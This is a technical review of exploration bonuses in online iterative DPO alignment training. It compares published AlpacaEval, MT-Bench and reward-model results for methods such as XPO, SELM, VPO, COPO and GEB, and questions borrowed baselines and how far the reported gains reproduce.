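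Language models don't store a separate logit for each response. The probabilities of all responses depend on the same weights, so lowering one changes many others, and some of the probability it loses may go to good responses that the model has never generated. The example shows only that the formula doesn't ensure this.

In some small problems, the bonus does behave like exploration, which should make results worse early on and better later. Cen and colleagues ran VPO on a task with ten possible responses and averaged 50 runs. With a suitable weight, the bonus slightly increased the total shortfall over the first 100 rounds but reduced it in the long run.

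### Is the theoretical bonus a constant?

Li and colleagues, who introduced GEB, object to the theory itself. They start from the best value $V(r)$, which for one prompt equals $\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Replacing the reward with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, gives

$$V = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta \log \sum_y \pi(y) = \beta \log 1 = 0$$

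The bonus is zero for every possible model, so including it can't change which model is best.

The algebra is correct, but it describes a bonus without a fixed reward level. Such a bonus can raise only the overall level, which has no effect on the model, as the example of adding 10 to every reward shows. Cen and colleagues identified this ambiguity and introduced the calibration distribution to remove it. Zhang and colleagues subtract the reference model's average reward. The constant-bonus result therefore doesn't apply to the losses that VPO and SELM minimise. It doesn't undermine XPO's theorem either, because its proof uses the likelihood term directly.

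Li and colleagues accept that the implemented bonuses have an effect, which they attribute to adaptations and approximations. "Adaptation" is the better word for SELM, because its likelihood term follows exactly from the modified objective. VPO uses an approximation. Its calibration distribution must have an average reward of zero, but according to Li and colleagues, the implementation substitutes rejected responses, whose rewards are not guaranteed to average zero.

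The objection is stronger when training uses a different penalty. The usual KL penalty, often called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead. With a forward KL penalty, Li and colleagues find that the theoretical bonus becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

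Training maximises this bonus, which reaches its highest possible value, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The bonus therefore pulls the model back to its starting point. It is SELM's term with the sign reversed, and VPO uses the same term offline to implement pessimism when the reference model is the calibration distribution. Li and colleagues prove a similar pull towards the reference model for a wider family of penalties, including one based on the Hellinger distance.

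Two starting models were also trained with the theoretical bonus, under forward KL and Hellinger penalties. In three of the four cases, the win rate on held-out prompts was lower than without a bonus.

### What GEB puts in its place

GEB makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model, to counteract the pull towards it. Under the usual KL penalty, the result is simple. Leaving out constants, the bonus is

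$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u(\pi(y))]$$

where $u$ can be any decreasing function of the response's probability, as long as it stays large enough. Li and colleagues test three versions, based on $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\text{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. Choosing $-\log\pi$ gives the XPO and SELM term again, so GEB classes those implemented bonuses as optimistic.

Unlike the $-\log\pi$ bonus, the $-\pi$ bonus moves the model away from its most common response without waiting for DPO to start the change. In the three-response example, the $-\pi$ bonus initially pushes the probabilities of A, B and C down with strengths of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Since probabilities must sum to 1, A loses while B and C gain, though B gains more than C. The $-\log\pi$ bonus pushes all three down with a strength of 1, so the pushes cancel.

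Whole responses also have extremely small probabilities. A response with a log-probability of −115 has a probability of about $10^{-50}$, which makes $-\pi$ practically zero and $1/\pi$ enormous. A usable implementation needs to rescale the probability, for instance by averaging over tokens, but the rescaled bonus may no longer rank whole responses by rarity.

### Does GEB's definition of optimism settle the matter?

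Li and colleagues define a bonus as optimistic if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y)}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{bonus}}}{\partial \pi(y)}\right) < 0$$

where $\pi_s$ describes how past rounds sampled responses. In words, the bonus must treat a response more favourably if past sampling produced it less often. "More favourably" can mean pushing it down less hard, which is how the GEB bonuses meet the condition.

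They can't compute $\pi_s$ directly, so they use the reference model instead. This is reasonable in the first round, when the reference model writes the responses, but it becomes less accurate as training proceeds. Suppose the reference model writes a certain style of answer 1% of the time and the current model writes it 60% of the time. By the third round, the oracle may have judged thousands of examples of that style, yet it still counts as unexplored under the definition. Li and colleagues note that earlier checkpoints could be used instead. SELM reduces the problem by resetting the reference model each round, so that its bonus lowers the probability of responses typical of the previous round.

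A more basic limitation is that the definition doesn't include reward. Optimism originally meant trying responses that, given the data, could still turn out to be very good. Nonsense is rare under the reference model, but a few comparisons are enough to show that it is bad. GEB's theorem proves that its bonuses satisfy the derivative condition, but not that they find good responses with fewer labels, which XPO's theorem does show for its own bonus under its own assumptions.

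The implementation also departs from the definition by applying the bonus only to rejected responses. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. If they did, the bonus would make rare responses even less likely, which is the opposite of its purpose. But both responses in a pair come from the same model in these experiments, so the rejected one need not be the rarer of the two.

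Restricting the bonus to rejected responses makes it resemble a heavier penalty on them. In the DPO update, a pair with weight $w$ raises $\log\pi(y_w)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y_l)$ with equal strength, $\beta w$. A VPO-style bonus on the rejected response increases the downward push to $\beta(w+\alpha)$. The extra push remains even after the model has learned the pair and $w$ is close to zero. It applies to whichever response the oracle rejected, however rare that response is. Li and colleagues found that the restriction improved the win rate in all nine settings they compared, by 0.07 to 2.58 points. Part of GEB's gain may therefore come from stronger use of the labels the model already has.

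### What the trained models sample

The most direct way to check for exploration is to look at the responses the trained models write. Li and colleagues report that models trained with GEB write more responses that have a low probability under the reference model. This fits their account, but longer responses tend to have lower total probabilities, so the change could partly reflect length.

The bonus hardly changes the measured variety of the responses. The share of distinct four-word sequences is 84.2% for plain DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% for the three GEB versions. GPT-4 rated the responses about equally coherent, which at least suggests that the bonus isn't producing nonsense.

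Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured how evenly the collected pairs spread over the 512 dimensions of their representation. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, plain DPO scored 0.73, XPO 0.75, SE-POPO's bonus 0.77 and DEPO 0.81. The ordering supports the claim that bonuses broaden the data, but it doesn't show that DEPO's uncertainty radius is responsible, because the radius changes the update so little.

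A simulation by Li and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a bonus can uncover a rare response. They set up 1,000 possible actions and made the best one very unlikely at the start. Plain DPO settled on a worse action, while all three GEB versions found the best. Each run used 160,000 comparisons, an average of 160 per action, which is more than a language model could ever get for each of its possible responses.

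### Bonuses with the opposite sign

Several methods add a term that raises the likelihood of familiar responses, which should do harm if the gains come from lowering it. Cen and colleagues cite DPO-Positive, which keeps preferred responses from losing probability during DPO, and Iterative RPO, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to improve reasoning. In their own offline experiments, VPO with the pessimistic sign kept its accuracy on science questions during long training, while DPO's accuracy fell.

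These results don't directly contradict the case for exploration bonuses. Raising preferred responses and lowering rejected ones both widen the gap between them, and pessimism is appropriate when no new labels will be collected. The online method of Nan and colleagues is a closer comparison. It raises the likelihood of the model's own recent responses to stabilise training, and uses a second sampler to explore.

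Li and colleagues' experiments with forward KL come close to testing whether the bonus's sign matters. The theoretical bonus raises the likelihood of reference responses, while the GEB bonuses lower it. Starting from Mistral, the theoretical bonus reduced the held-out win rate from 51.1% to 47.5%, as their argument implies. Starting from Llama-3-8B, however, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 17.8 to 19.6, and the three GEB versions scored between 19.6 and 20.1. Bonuses with opposite effects on likelihood produced nearly the same gain on that benchmark.

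A cleaner test would use the standard KL penalty and train the same model on the same kind of responses with bonus weights of $+\alpha$, 0 and $-\alpha$, repeating each run several times. If $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ both raised the score by similar amounts, exploration probably wouldn't explain the gain.

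## How much does a bonus add to iterative DPO?

The papers introducing XPO, SELM, VPO and COPO each compare a model trained with their bonus to one trained with plain iterative DPO. After three rounds, the models trained with a bonus scored between 0.04 points lower and 4.72 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, and in four of the six comparisons they scored 1.5 to 2.4 points higher. Over the same three rounds, plain DPO improved on the starting models by 10 to 18 points.

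As with SELM, the headline gains are much larger because they are measured from the SFT model. Cen and colleagues report a gain of 14.52 points over Zephyr-7B-SFT for VPO. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced COPO in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration* and report a gain of up to 19.20 points over the same model. The table shows only what the bonus added, using length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after round 3.

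| Method | Starting model | Preference oracle | Plain DPO | With bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 8B pairwise model | 27.33 | 29.35 | +2.02 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | PairRM, 0.4B | 22.19 | 24.25 | +2.06 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM, 0.4B | 33.17 | 34.67 | +1.50 |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | PairRM, 0.4B | 22.19 | 22.15 | −0.04 |
| COPO | Zephyr-7B | PairRM, 0.4B | 22.19 | 26.91 | +4.72 |
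| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM, 0.4B | 33.17 | 35.54 | +2.37 |

COPO has the largest gain of the four and is the only one whose bonus estimates how unfamiliar a response is. The estimate depends on how often similar responses have appeared in the data, but a language model rarely writes the same text twice, so exact counts are useless. Bai and colleagues instead estimate the counts with a small neural network. Each time a response appears in the data, they generate a set of coin flips, each scored +1 or −1, and train the network to predict the scores from the language model's internal representation of the response. Since the flips are random, the best prediction for a response seen $m$ times is the average of its $m$ sets of scores. The mean square of that average is about $1/m$, so the count can be estimated from the network's output. The bonus is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and training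 raises the probability of responses with a large bonus.

### Five of the six comparisons rely on the same DPO runs

The DPO column has only three different numbers, two of them from Zhang and colleagues. They wrote their own version of iterative DPO, tuned settings such as batch size and learning rate for it, and then trained SELM with the same settings. This is fair to the baseline and, if anything, favours DPO.

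Cen and colleagues took their DPO scores from that paper. Bai and colleagues appear to have done the same, because their DPO and SELM rows match those of Zhang and colleagues in every column, including average response length. The five comparisons are therefore not independent. If the Zephyr DPO run happened to score a point too low, the gains over DPO for SELM, VPO and COPO would all be overstated by a point.

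With a borrowed baseline, the measured gain also reflects every other difference between the two groups' runs, such as the code and the evaluation date. For example, Cen and colleagues split the UltraFeedback prompts into four parts instead of three, so each VPO round had about 15,000 prompts, while each DPO round had about 20,000.

COPO's results show why this matters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bai and colleagues tried three bonus weights:

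| | No bonus (DPO, from Zhang and colleagues) | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.10 | Weight 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 30.89 | 32.89 | 33.68 | 33.70 |
| Round 2 | 33.91 | 33.18 | 34.30 | 34.61 |
| Round 3 | 33.17 | 33.76 | 35.54 | 34.82 |

As the bonus weight approaches zero, COPO turns into iterative DPO, so its score should approach DPO's. But in the first round, COPO with the smallest weight already scores 2 points above DPO, and a weight 50 times larger adds only another 0.81. Either a very small bonus produces most of the gain, or some of the gap comes from differences between the two groups' runs. Running Bai and colleagues' code with a weight of zero would distinguish these explanations. By the third round, the gap between weights of 0.01 and 0.10 is 1.78 points. Both of those runs come from the same group, so this gap is better evidence for COPO than its 2.37-point lead over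 the DPO baseline taken from another group, although it compares a tuned weight with an untuned one.

The measured gain also depends on which rounds are compared. Plain DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest in round 2, at 33.91. Compared with that score, SELM's lead shrinks to 0.76 points and COPO's to 1.63. Cen and colleagues say VPO beats DPO based on VPO's first-round score of 22.53, which is 0.34 points above DPO's best round. VPO scored lower in every later round.

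VPO's length-controlled and raw win rates in the second round, 21.84 and 18.78, are identical to SELM's, although the response lengths and MT-Bench scores differ slightly. Both matches are unlikely to be chance, and a copying error seems the simplest explanation. The third-round comparison doesn't depend on these second-round figures.

Xie and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they trained the DPO baseline themselves and evaluated every model with the same configuration. Their 2.02-point gain equals about 16 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They caution that a different random seed can move chat win rates by 3 to 4 points.

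### When the gain appears

If a bonus works by exploration, it should help mainly from the second round on. In the first round, the starting model writes the new responses before the bonus has affected it, so runs with and without the bonus learn from the same kind of data. Any first-round gain must come from the changed loss using the data differently, a difference in set-up, or noise. In later rounds, a model trained with the bonus writes the responses, which may include some that plain DPO would have missed.

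| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | −1.13 | +0.97 | +2.02 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | −0.01 | −0.28 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.20 | −0.38 | +1.50 |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | +2.00 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | +5.90 | +5.09 | +4.72 |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.79 | +0.39 | +2.37 |

The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 difference from plain DPO in the same round. XPO and SELM fit the exploration account fairly well, since they start level with DPO or slightly behind and finish ahead. XPO shows the same pattern on Arena-Hard, where the difference goes from −0.5 to +3.1 and then +2.3.

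On Zephyr, COPO's full gain appears after one round and then shrinks. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to better coverage of possible responses, but in the first round COPO had not yet collected any data with a model trained with the bonus. They note that average response length rose from 1,655 to 1,739 characters in the last round while the length-controlled score fell, and suspect that the bonus encourages longer answers because these look novel.

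Cen and colleagues also tested VPO against their own DPO baseline by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts. A larger PaLM 2 served as the oracle, and they updated the model continuously instead of in three large rounds. During training, VPO's win rate against the SFT model fluctuated more than DPO's, and it fluctuated more with a weight of 0.1 than with 0.01. Later in training VPO moved ahead, and the larger weight did better in direct comparisons with DPO. Cen and colleagues suggest that collecting more varied data slows learning at first but improves the model later. Theory predicts this pattern, and it supports VPO better than the AlpacaEval scores do.

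### How strong was XPO's bonus?

The pattern in XPO's scores is harder to attribute to the bonus because the bonus weight was so small. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.00001 in the first round, 0.000005 in the second, and zero in the third, so the third round was plain DPO. Any advantage in that round had to come from the model and preference pairs that the first two rounds produced.

Even with its first-round weight, the bonus is tiny compared with the DPO loss. When β is 0.1 and a pair's gradient weight is at its initial value of 0.5, DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a strength of 0.05 and lowers that of the rejected one equally. By the paper's formula, the bonus has a strength of 0.00001, which is 5,000 times weaker. The two are equally strong only once the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 0.0001, when the model already assigns a 99.99% probability to the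 oracle's preference.

SELM provides a useful point of comparison. Zhang and colleagues tried several weights on Zephyr and found that $\alpha = 0.0001$ gave results very similar to plain DPO. SELM's formula multiplies the weight by β, so relative to the initial DPO gradient this setting has a strength of

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{0.5\,\beta} = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = \frac{1}{5000}$$

which is exactly the relative strength of XPO's bonus in its first round. (The pseudocode for SELM leaves out the β. With β below 1, SELM's bonus would then be stronger than this, and XPO's weaker by comparison.) If XPO's code follows its formula, its bonus was no stronger than one that another group found to make almost no difference.

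XPO's bonus could still have had an effect. It acts in the same direction at every step, whereas the effects of different preference pairs partly cancel, and small changes in a model can grow when its own responses become the next round's data. But a factor of 5,000 is a large difference to overcome, and ordinary variation between runs could produce a 2-point gap even if the bonus had no effect.

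### MT-Bench and academic benchmarks

After the third round on Zephyr, SELM and VPO each score 0.15 points higher than DPO on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, and COPO scores 0.33 higher. On the other base model, SELM leads DPO by 0.07 and COPO leads by 0.14. More than half of SELM's and VPO's lead on Zephyr comes from a drop in DPO's own score, from 7.55 to 7.46, in the last round.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on nine academic benchmarks, mostly to check that training for chat had not damaged other abilities:

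| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT model | DPO, round 3 | XPO, round 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | Entrance and professional exams | 43.71 | 46.92 | 47.48 | +0.56 |
| ANLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 40.16 | 47.72 | 48.09 | +0.37 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 62.48 | 63.55 | 63.72 | +0.17 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.37 | 28.73 | 29.49 | +0.76 |
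| GSM8K | School maths problems | 73.46 | 72.93 | 75.97 | +3.04 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 56.23 | 57.00 | 56.23 | −0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 53.43 | 61.79 | 59.74 | −2.05 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 78.66 | 79.65 | 79.16 | −0.49 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 76.64 | 76.95 | 76.64 | −0.31 |
| Average | | 57.24 | 59.47 | 59.61 | +0.14 |

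XPO leads on the first five benchmarks, which appear in the paper's main results, but trails on the last four, which appear in an appendix, so a reader who skips the appendix gets too favourable an impression. Over all nine, the two methods are practically tied. XPO's scores on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande match the SFT model's to two decimals, which could be a coincidence or another copying error.

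GSM8K is the only academic benchmark with a sizeable gain. Plain DPO reached 77.79 in the first round and then dropped to 72.10, while XPO fell from 76.57 to 75.51. XPO lost less of its early improvement but never matched DPO's first-round score.

The other methods show something similar, but only where plain DPO lowered accuracy. On Zephyr, GSM8K accuracy fell from 47.2% to 43.2% over three rounds of plain DPO. It ended at 43.8% with SELM and 47.0% with COPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where plain DPO improved accuracy from 76.7% to 80.1%, SELM ended at 80.1% and COPO at 80.2%. A bonus may help preserve mathematical ability when repeated DPO would erode it. However, SELM's small effect on Zephyr is evidence against this, and COPO's larger effect depends on the borrowed baseline.

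### What the published versions kept

XPO's scores all come from the first version of the paper, from May 2024. Xie and colleagues dropped the experiments from the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 and described their focus as "purely theoretical", though they still recommend XPO as a practical replacement for online DPO. The scores may still be correct, but the published paper contains no benchmark evidence for the bonus.

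SELM appeared in the journal TMLR in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues still state in the abstract that it significantly improves both starting models on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. COPO's scores are in its ICLR paper, and VPO's AlpacaEval scores are in a February 2025 revision.

### How much of the gain survives without the bonus?

XPO's scores allow a simple calculation. If training starts from a score of $S$, the share of the final gain that plain DPO achieves is

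$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{DPO} - S}{\text{XPO} - S}$$

On AlpacaEval 2, the SFT model scores 9.08. Iterative DPO improves on that by 18.25 points and XPO by 20.27, so iterative DPO achieves 90% of XPO's gain without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the SFT model scores 9.4, iterative DPO 24.9 and XPO 27.2, which makes the share 87%.

Most of DPO's gain comes in the first round, which raises its AlpacaEval 2 score to 23.27 and accounts for 14.19 of the 18.25 points it gains in total. Measured from that first-round score, DPO gains 4.06 points and XPO gains 6.08, so DPO's gain is 67% of XPO's. On Arena-Hard, where DPO scores 19.2 after one round, the same calculation gives 71%.

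The bonus adds the same 2.02 points in both AlpacaEval calculations. Counting from the SFT model just adds another 14.19 points to the top and bottom of the fraction, which moves it closer to 1. The effect is even larger for some of the other methods:

| Comparison | Share counted from the base model | Share counted from DPO's first round |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 90% | 67% |
| XPO, Arena-Hard | 87% | 71% |
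| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 87% | 45% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87% | 60% |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 100% | 102% |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | 75% | 26% |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81% | 49% |

The right starting point for measuring gains depends on the question. A developer who has an SFT model and wants to know whether plain DPO is good enough should measure from the SFT model. But that measurement doesn't show how much of the benefit of *online* training depends on the bonus, because it includes the first round, which is hardly online.

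In XPO's experiments, the reference model writes every response in the first round. The oracle labels them in one batch, and the model then trains for two epochs with no new labels. This fits Xie and colleagues' definition of offline training as learning from labelled pairs sampled from the reference model. The responses suit the model better than those in many offline datasets, which came from other models. But the labels give no feedback on anything the model has learned, so the benefit of online training can begin only in the second round.

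### The missing offline arm

DPO's first round is still an imperfect stand-in for offline training because it uses only a third of the full run's roughly 60,000 labels. Some of the improvement after round 1 could come from the extra 40,000 labels, not from training on responses written by the updated model. In a proper offline comparison, the reference model would write both responses to all 60,000 prompts, the same oracle would label the pairs, and training would use the same settings.

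The share of the gain still credited to plain DPO depends heavily on that arm's score. If it scored 25 on AlpacaEval 2, plain DPO would account for 2.33 of the 4.35 points gained by going online and adding the bonus, or 54%. If it scored 20, because longer training on old responses hurt performance, the share would be 78%. Dong and colleagues' offline DPO run scored 22.5 with the same family of models, which would give 71%, but scores from different papers can't safely be combined.

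For a fair comparison, the offline arm would need the same number of updates as well as the same number of labels, or at least a stopping point chosen in the same way. XPO's algorithm keeps all earlier pairs, so it trains for two epochs on 20,000 pairs, then on 40,000, then on 60,000, which is 240,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. Two epochs of offline training on 60,000 pairs would give half as many.

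SELM's Zephyr experiment has an offline stage, but it doesn't fill this gap. Measured from the score of 15.41 after that stage, DPO without the bonus achieves 77% of SELM's gain. The offline model had far fewer labels and updates than the online models, so 77% probably overstates what online training achieved without the bonus.

One study, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared offline DPO, passive online DPO and its own active method, SEA, on Reddit summaries with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods used the DPO loss, and the training oracle judged the summaries against reference summaries. SEA had the highest win rates at all three sizes.

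But SEA explores differently from the four bonuses. It keeps a reward model that represents its own uncertainty, draws one plausible set of rewards from it, and looks for responses that score well under that draw (Thompson sampling). This changes which responses the oracle compares, whereas the bonuses add a likelihood term to the loss. Liu and colleagues also compared the three arms at convergence, so their results don't show what each method achieves with a fixed number of labels. Their experiment can therefore measure SEA's gain over passive online training, but not how much of XPO's or SELM's gain would remain without the bonus.

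Liu and colleagues also point out that the XPO and SELM experiments may put the bonuses at a disadvantage by running for only a few rounds. A model trained with the bonus writes the responses in just two of the three rounds, so exploration has little time to improve the results. Liu and colleagues favour updating the model continuously, as Cen and colleagues did in the summarisation test where VPO fell behind DPO at first and later overtook it.

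## Do the gains reappear when other groups rerun the methods?

Only some of the gains reappear. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 compare a new method with at least one earlier exploration bonus, so they test the earlier bonuses outside the groups that invented them. On chat prompts, eight of their comparisons between an earlier bonus and plain iterative DPO appear independent. The earlier bonuses (XPO, SELM and VPO) did better than plain iterative DPO in four of these and worse in the other four. The new methods nearly always did better, but their own developers ran those tests.

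Three of the papers introduced SE-POPO, GEB and DEPO. In the fourth, Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, the practical version of their Nash method with a second sampler. The fifth, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), introduced DPO-COV, which combines XPO's optimistic term with an allowance for wrong labels and a penalty on length. XPO appears in all five papers, while SELM and VPO appear only in GEB's. None of the five includes COPO, which had the largest reported gain of the original four.

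The table shows each method's difference from plain DPO after three rounds. In the "training oracle" rows, the reward model that labelled the training data also judges the answers to held-out prompts. DENPO is missing because Nan and colleagues did not train a plain DPO baseline.

| Paper and starting model | Measure | Plain DPO | XPO | SELM | VPO | Newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.10 | +2.13 | | | SE-POPO +4.02 |
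| SE-POPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | Training oracle | 72.37 | +0.64 | | | SE-POPO +0.96 |
| GEB, Llama-3-8B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.72 | | | | GEB −0.82 to +2.55 |
| GEB, Llama-3-8B after SFT | Training oracle | 73.11 | −0.71 | +1.08 | −1.50 | GEB +1.23 to +1.87 |
| GEB, Mistral-Instruct | Training oracle | 78.42 | +1.29 | −0.86 | +0.15 | GEB +1.29 to +2.58 |
| DPO-COV, Zephyr-7B-Gemma | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.58 | −0.35 | | | DPO-COV +1.29 |
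| DEPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.14 | +2.09 | | | SE-POPO +3.99, DEPO +5.42 |
| DEPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | Training oracle | 72.5 | +0.4 | | | SE-POPO +0.7, DEPO +1.6 |

### XPO against plain DPO

XPO's best result outside its own paper comes from Chen and colleagues, who introduced SE-POPO. They built on Dong and colleagues' code and kept the usual starting model, prompts and three rounds, but used a different reward model as the oracle. XPO scored 2.13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 2.02-point lead in the original paper. Plain DPO achieved 92% of XPO's gain over the SFT model, compared with 90% in the original.

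XPO did less well on the other measures. It scored 0.07 points below DPO on MT-Bench. It led DPO under the training oracle by 0.64 points on held-out prompts and 0.50 on the AlpacaEval prompts. Its AlpacaEval answers averaged 2,346 characters, 4% more than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, which lowers the likelihood of the sampler's responses and so favours longer ones. AlpacaEval 2's length correction may not remove all of this advantage.

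The timing of the gains is consistent with exploration causing them. On held-out prompts, XPO led DPO by 0.18 points after the first round, 0.72 after the second and 0.64 after the third. SE-POPO's lead went from 0.14 to 1.65 and then 0.96. Both methods started roughly level with DPO and moved ahead once models trained with a bonus were generating the responses. On the AlpacaEval prompts, however, SE-POPO already led by 1.87 points after the first round, before its bonus could have changed the data.

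Li and colleagues, who introduced GEB, also started from Llama-3-8B and trained for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, but they used a different 8-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. XPO finished 0.71 points behind DPO on held-out prompts. When they started from Mistral-Instruct, XPO finished 1.29 points ahead. The two papers' results therefore conflict on whether XPO helps Llama-3-8B under the training oracle, although both differences for that model are below one point.

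DPO-COV's experiment comes closest to changing only the bonus. Plain DPO and XPO are both special cases of the DPO-COV loss, so Chen, Li and colleagues ran both from one formula, setting the optimism weight to zero for DPO and 0.005 for XPO. XPO scored 6.23% on AlpacaEval 2 and plain DPO 6.58%, a difference of about three prompts out of 805. The bonus was not especially weak, since relative to the initial DPO gradient it was about 50 times as strong as XPO's bonus in the first round of the original experiment.

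The experiment is still a poor test of exploration, because online training itself added so little. The starting model scored 4.92%, offline DPO 6.29% and online DPO 6.58%, a gain of only 0.29 points from going online. Mixing each round's new pairs with half of an existing offline dataset may have limited that gain, as may training with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. The optimism weight also matches the one chosen for the offline experiment, where the term has the opposite sign and encourages pessimism, so it may not suit optimism.

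### Are DEPO's baselines new runs?

The DEPO paper reports gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 of 2.09 points for XPO and 3.99 points for SE-POPO, which it labels POPO. These gains seem to confirm the SE-POPO results, but the baseline scores are too close to those of Chen and colleagues for the paper to count as a convincing independent rerun.

Both papers report two win rates and two average rewards for each of DPO, XPO and SE-POPO after each round. In the first two rounds, all 12 average rewards match to two decimals, and all 12 win rates match when rounded to one decimal. The third-round figures differ by at most 0.2 points. XPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2 (38.23) and MT-Bench (8.21) are the same in both papers.

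Zhang, Tang and colleagues, who introduced DEPO, print a margin beside each figure, typically about 0.25 for an average reward. If these margins reflect real variation between runs, a new run would match an old average reward to two decimals perhaps once in a few dozen attempts, so chance can't plausibly explain twelve matches out of twelve.

Two average rewards in a test of DEPO's sampler also match numbers that Chen and colleagues reported for plain DPO. When one response in each pair came from the reference model, the DEPO test found an average reward of −4.09 after the second round and −2.63 after the third. Chen and colleagues appear to have printed one of these numbers in the wrong row. The win rates in the two papers differ, so the rewards may have been carried over by mistake.

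DEPO's results at different bonus weights also seem inconsistent with the DPO baseline. Reducing the weight should bring DEPO closer to plain DPO. At the default weight, DEPO's average reward on held-out prompts was −1.94, compared with −2.36 for the baseline. At a tenth of that weight, its reward should fall between the two, but it was −3.89. The DEPO runs and the baseline may therefore differ in more than the bonus.

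For these reasons, XPO's lead in the DEPO paper shouldn't count as a second confirmation. DEPO's own lead of 5.42 points is also less certain than it looks, since the baseline seems to come from another group, as it did for VPO and COPO. The DEPO paper's code-generation experiment has no counterpart in the SE-POPO paper and does appear to be new. XPO slightly outperformed plain DPO in that experiment too.

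### SELM and VPO change sign between models

Only Li and colleagues reran SELM and VPO. They used the same iterative procedure for every method to isolate the effect of the bonus. The table gives the differences from plain DPO in win rate and average reward, both measured with the training oracle.

| Method | Llama: win rate | Llama: average reward | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
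| SELM | +1.08 | +0.0076 | −0.86 | +0.0050 |
| XPO | −0.71 | +0.0069 | +1.29 | +0.0012 |
| VPO | −1.50 | −0.0079 | +0.15 | −0.0054 |
| GEB, based on $-\pi$ | +1.23 | +0.0106 | +2.58 | +0.0062 |
| GEB, based on $1/\pi$ | +1.65 | +0.0052 | +1.58 | +0.0074 |
| GEB, based on arctanh | +1.87 | +0.0030 | +1.29 | +0.0079 |

Of the three older methods, SELM raises win rate on Llama and lowers it on Mistral, while XPO and VPO do the reverse. The six differences average −0.09 points, so the older bonuses as a group produced no gain in win rate on average.

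SELM and XPO look better on average reward, where they beat DPO on both models. VPO is behind DPO on both. In three of the six comparisons, the method with the higher win rate has the lower average reward, even though the same reward model produced both measures. This can happen because a win counts the same however large the margin, so a method that makes good answers better can raise the average reward without winning more often.

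Average reward is arguably the more direct test, since training aims to raise reward, but SELM's gain on Llama is less than 1% of plain DPO's average reward, and XPO's gain on Mistral is less than 0.2%. These results are at best weak support for the original claims about SELM and XPO. VPO had little gain to reproduce, since its AlpacaEval score after three rounds had only tied with DPO's.

SELM and XPO add nearly the same term to the loss, yet SELM's win rate is 1.79 points higher than XPO's on Llama and 2.15 points lower on Mistral. These differences are as large as the gain a bonus is supposed to produce, and they could come from the bonus weight, the handling of the reference model or chance.

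GEB's table includes the theoretical bonus, which is a constant under the usual KL penalty, so training with it is the same as running plain DPO. A separate run would have helped measure how much scores vary by chance. But the bonus's scores under that penalty match DPO's exactly on both models, which suggests that Li and colleagues entered one run twice.

Li and colleagues ran AlpacaEval only for DPO, the theoretical bonus and GEB, so their work includes no new AlpacaEval result for SELM or VPO.

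### How large are the newer methods' leads?

GEB's results are the most consistent. Its three versions beat plain DPO on held-out win rate in all 18 comparisons, by 0.29 to 3.00 points. The comparisons cover two starting models and three kinds of penalty, but they share only six DPO runs, so a DPO run that scored low by chance would inflate three of the leads.

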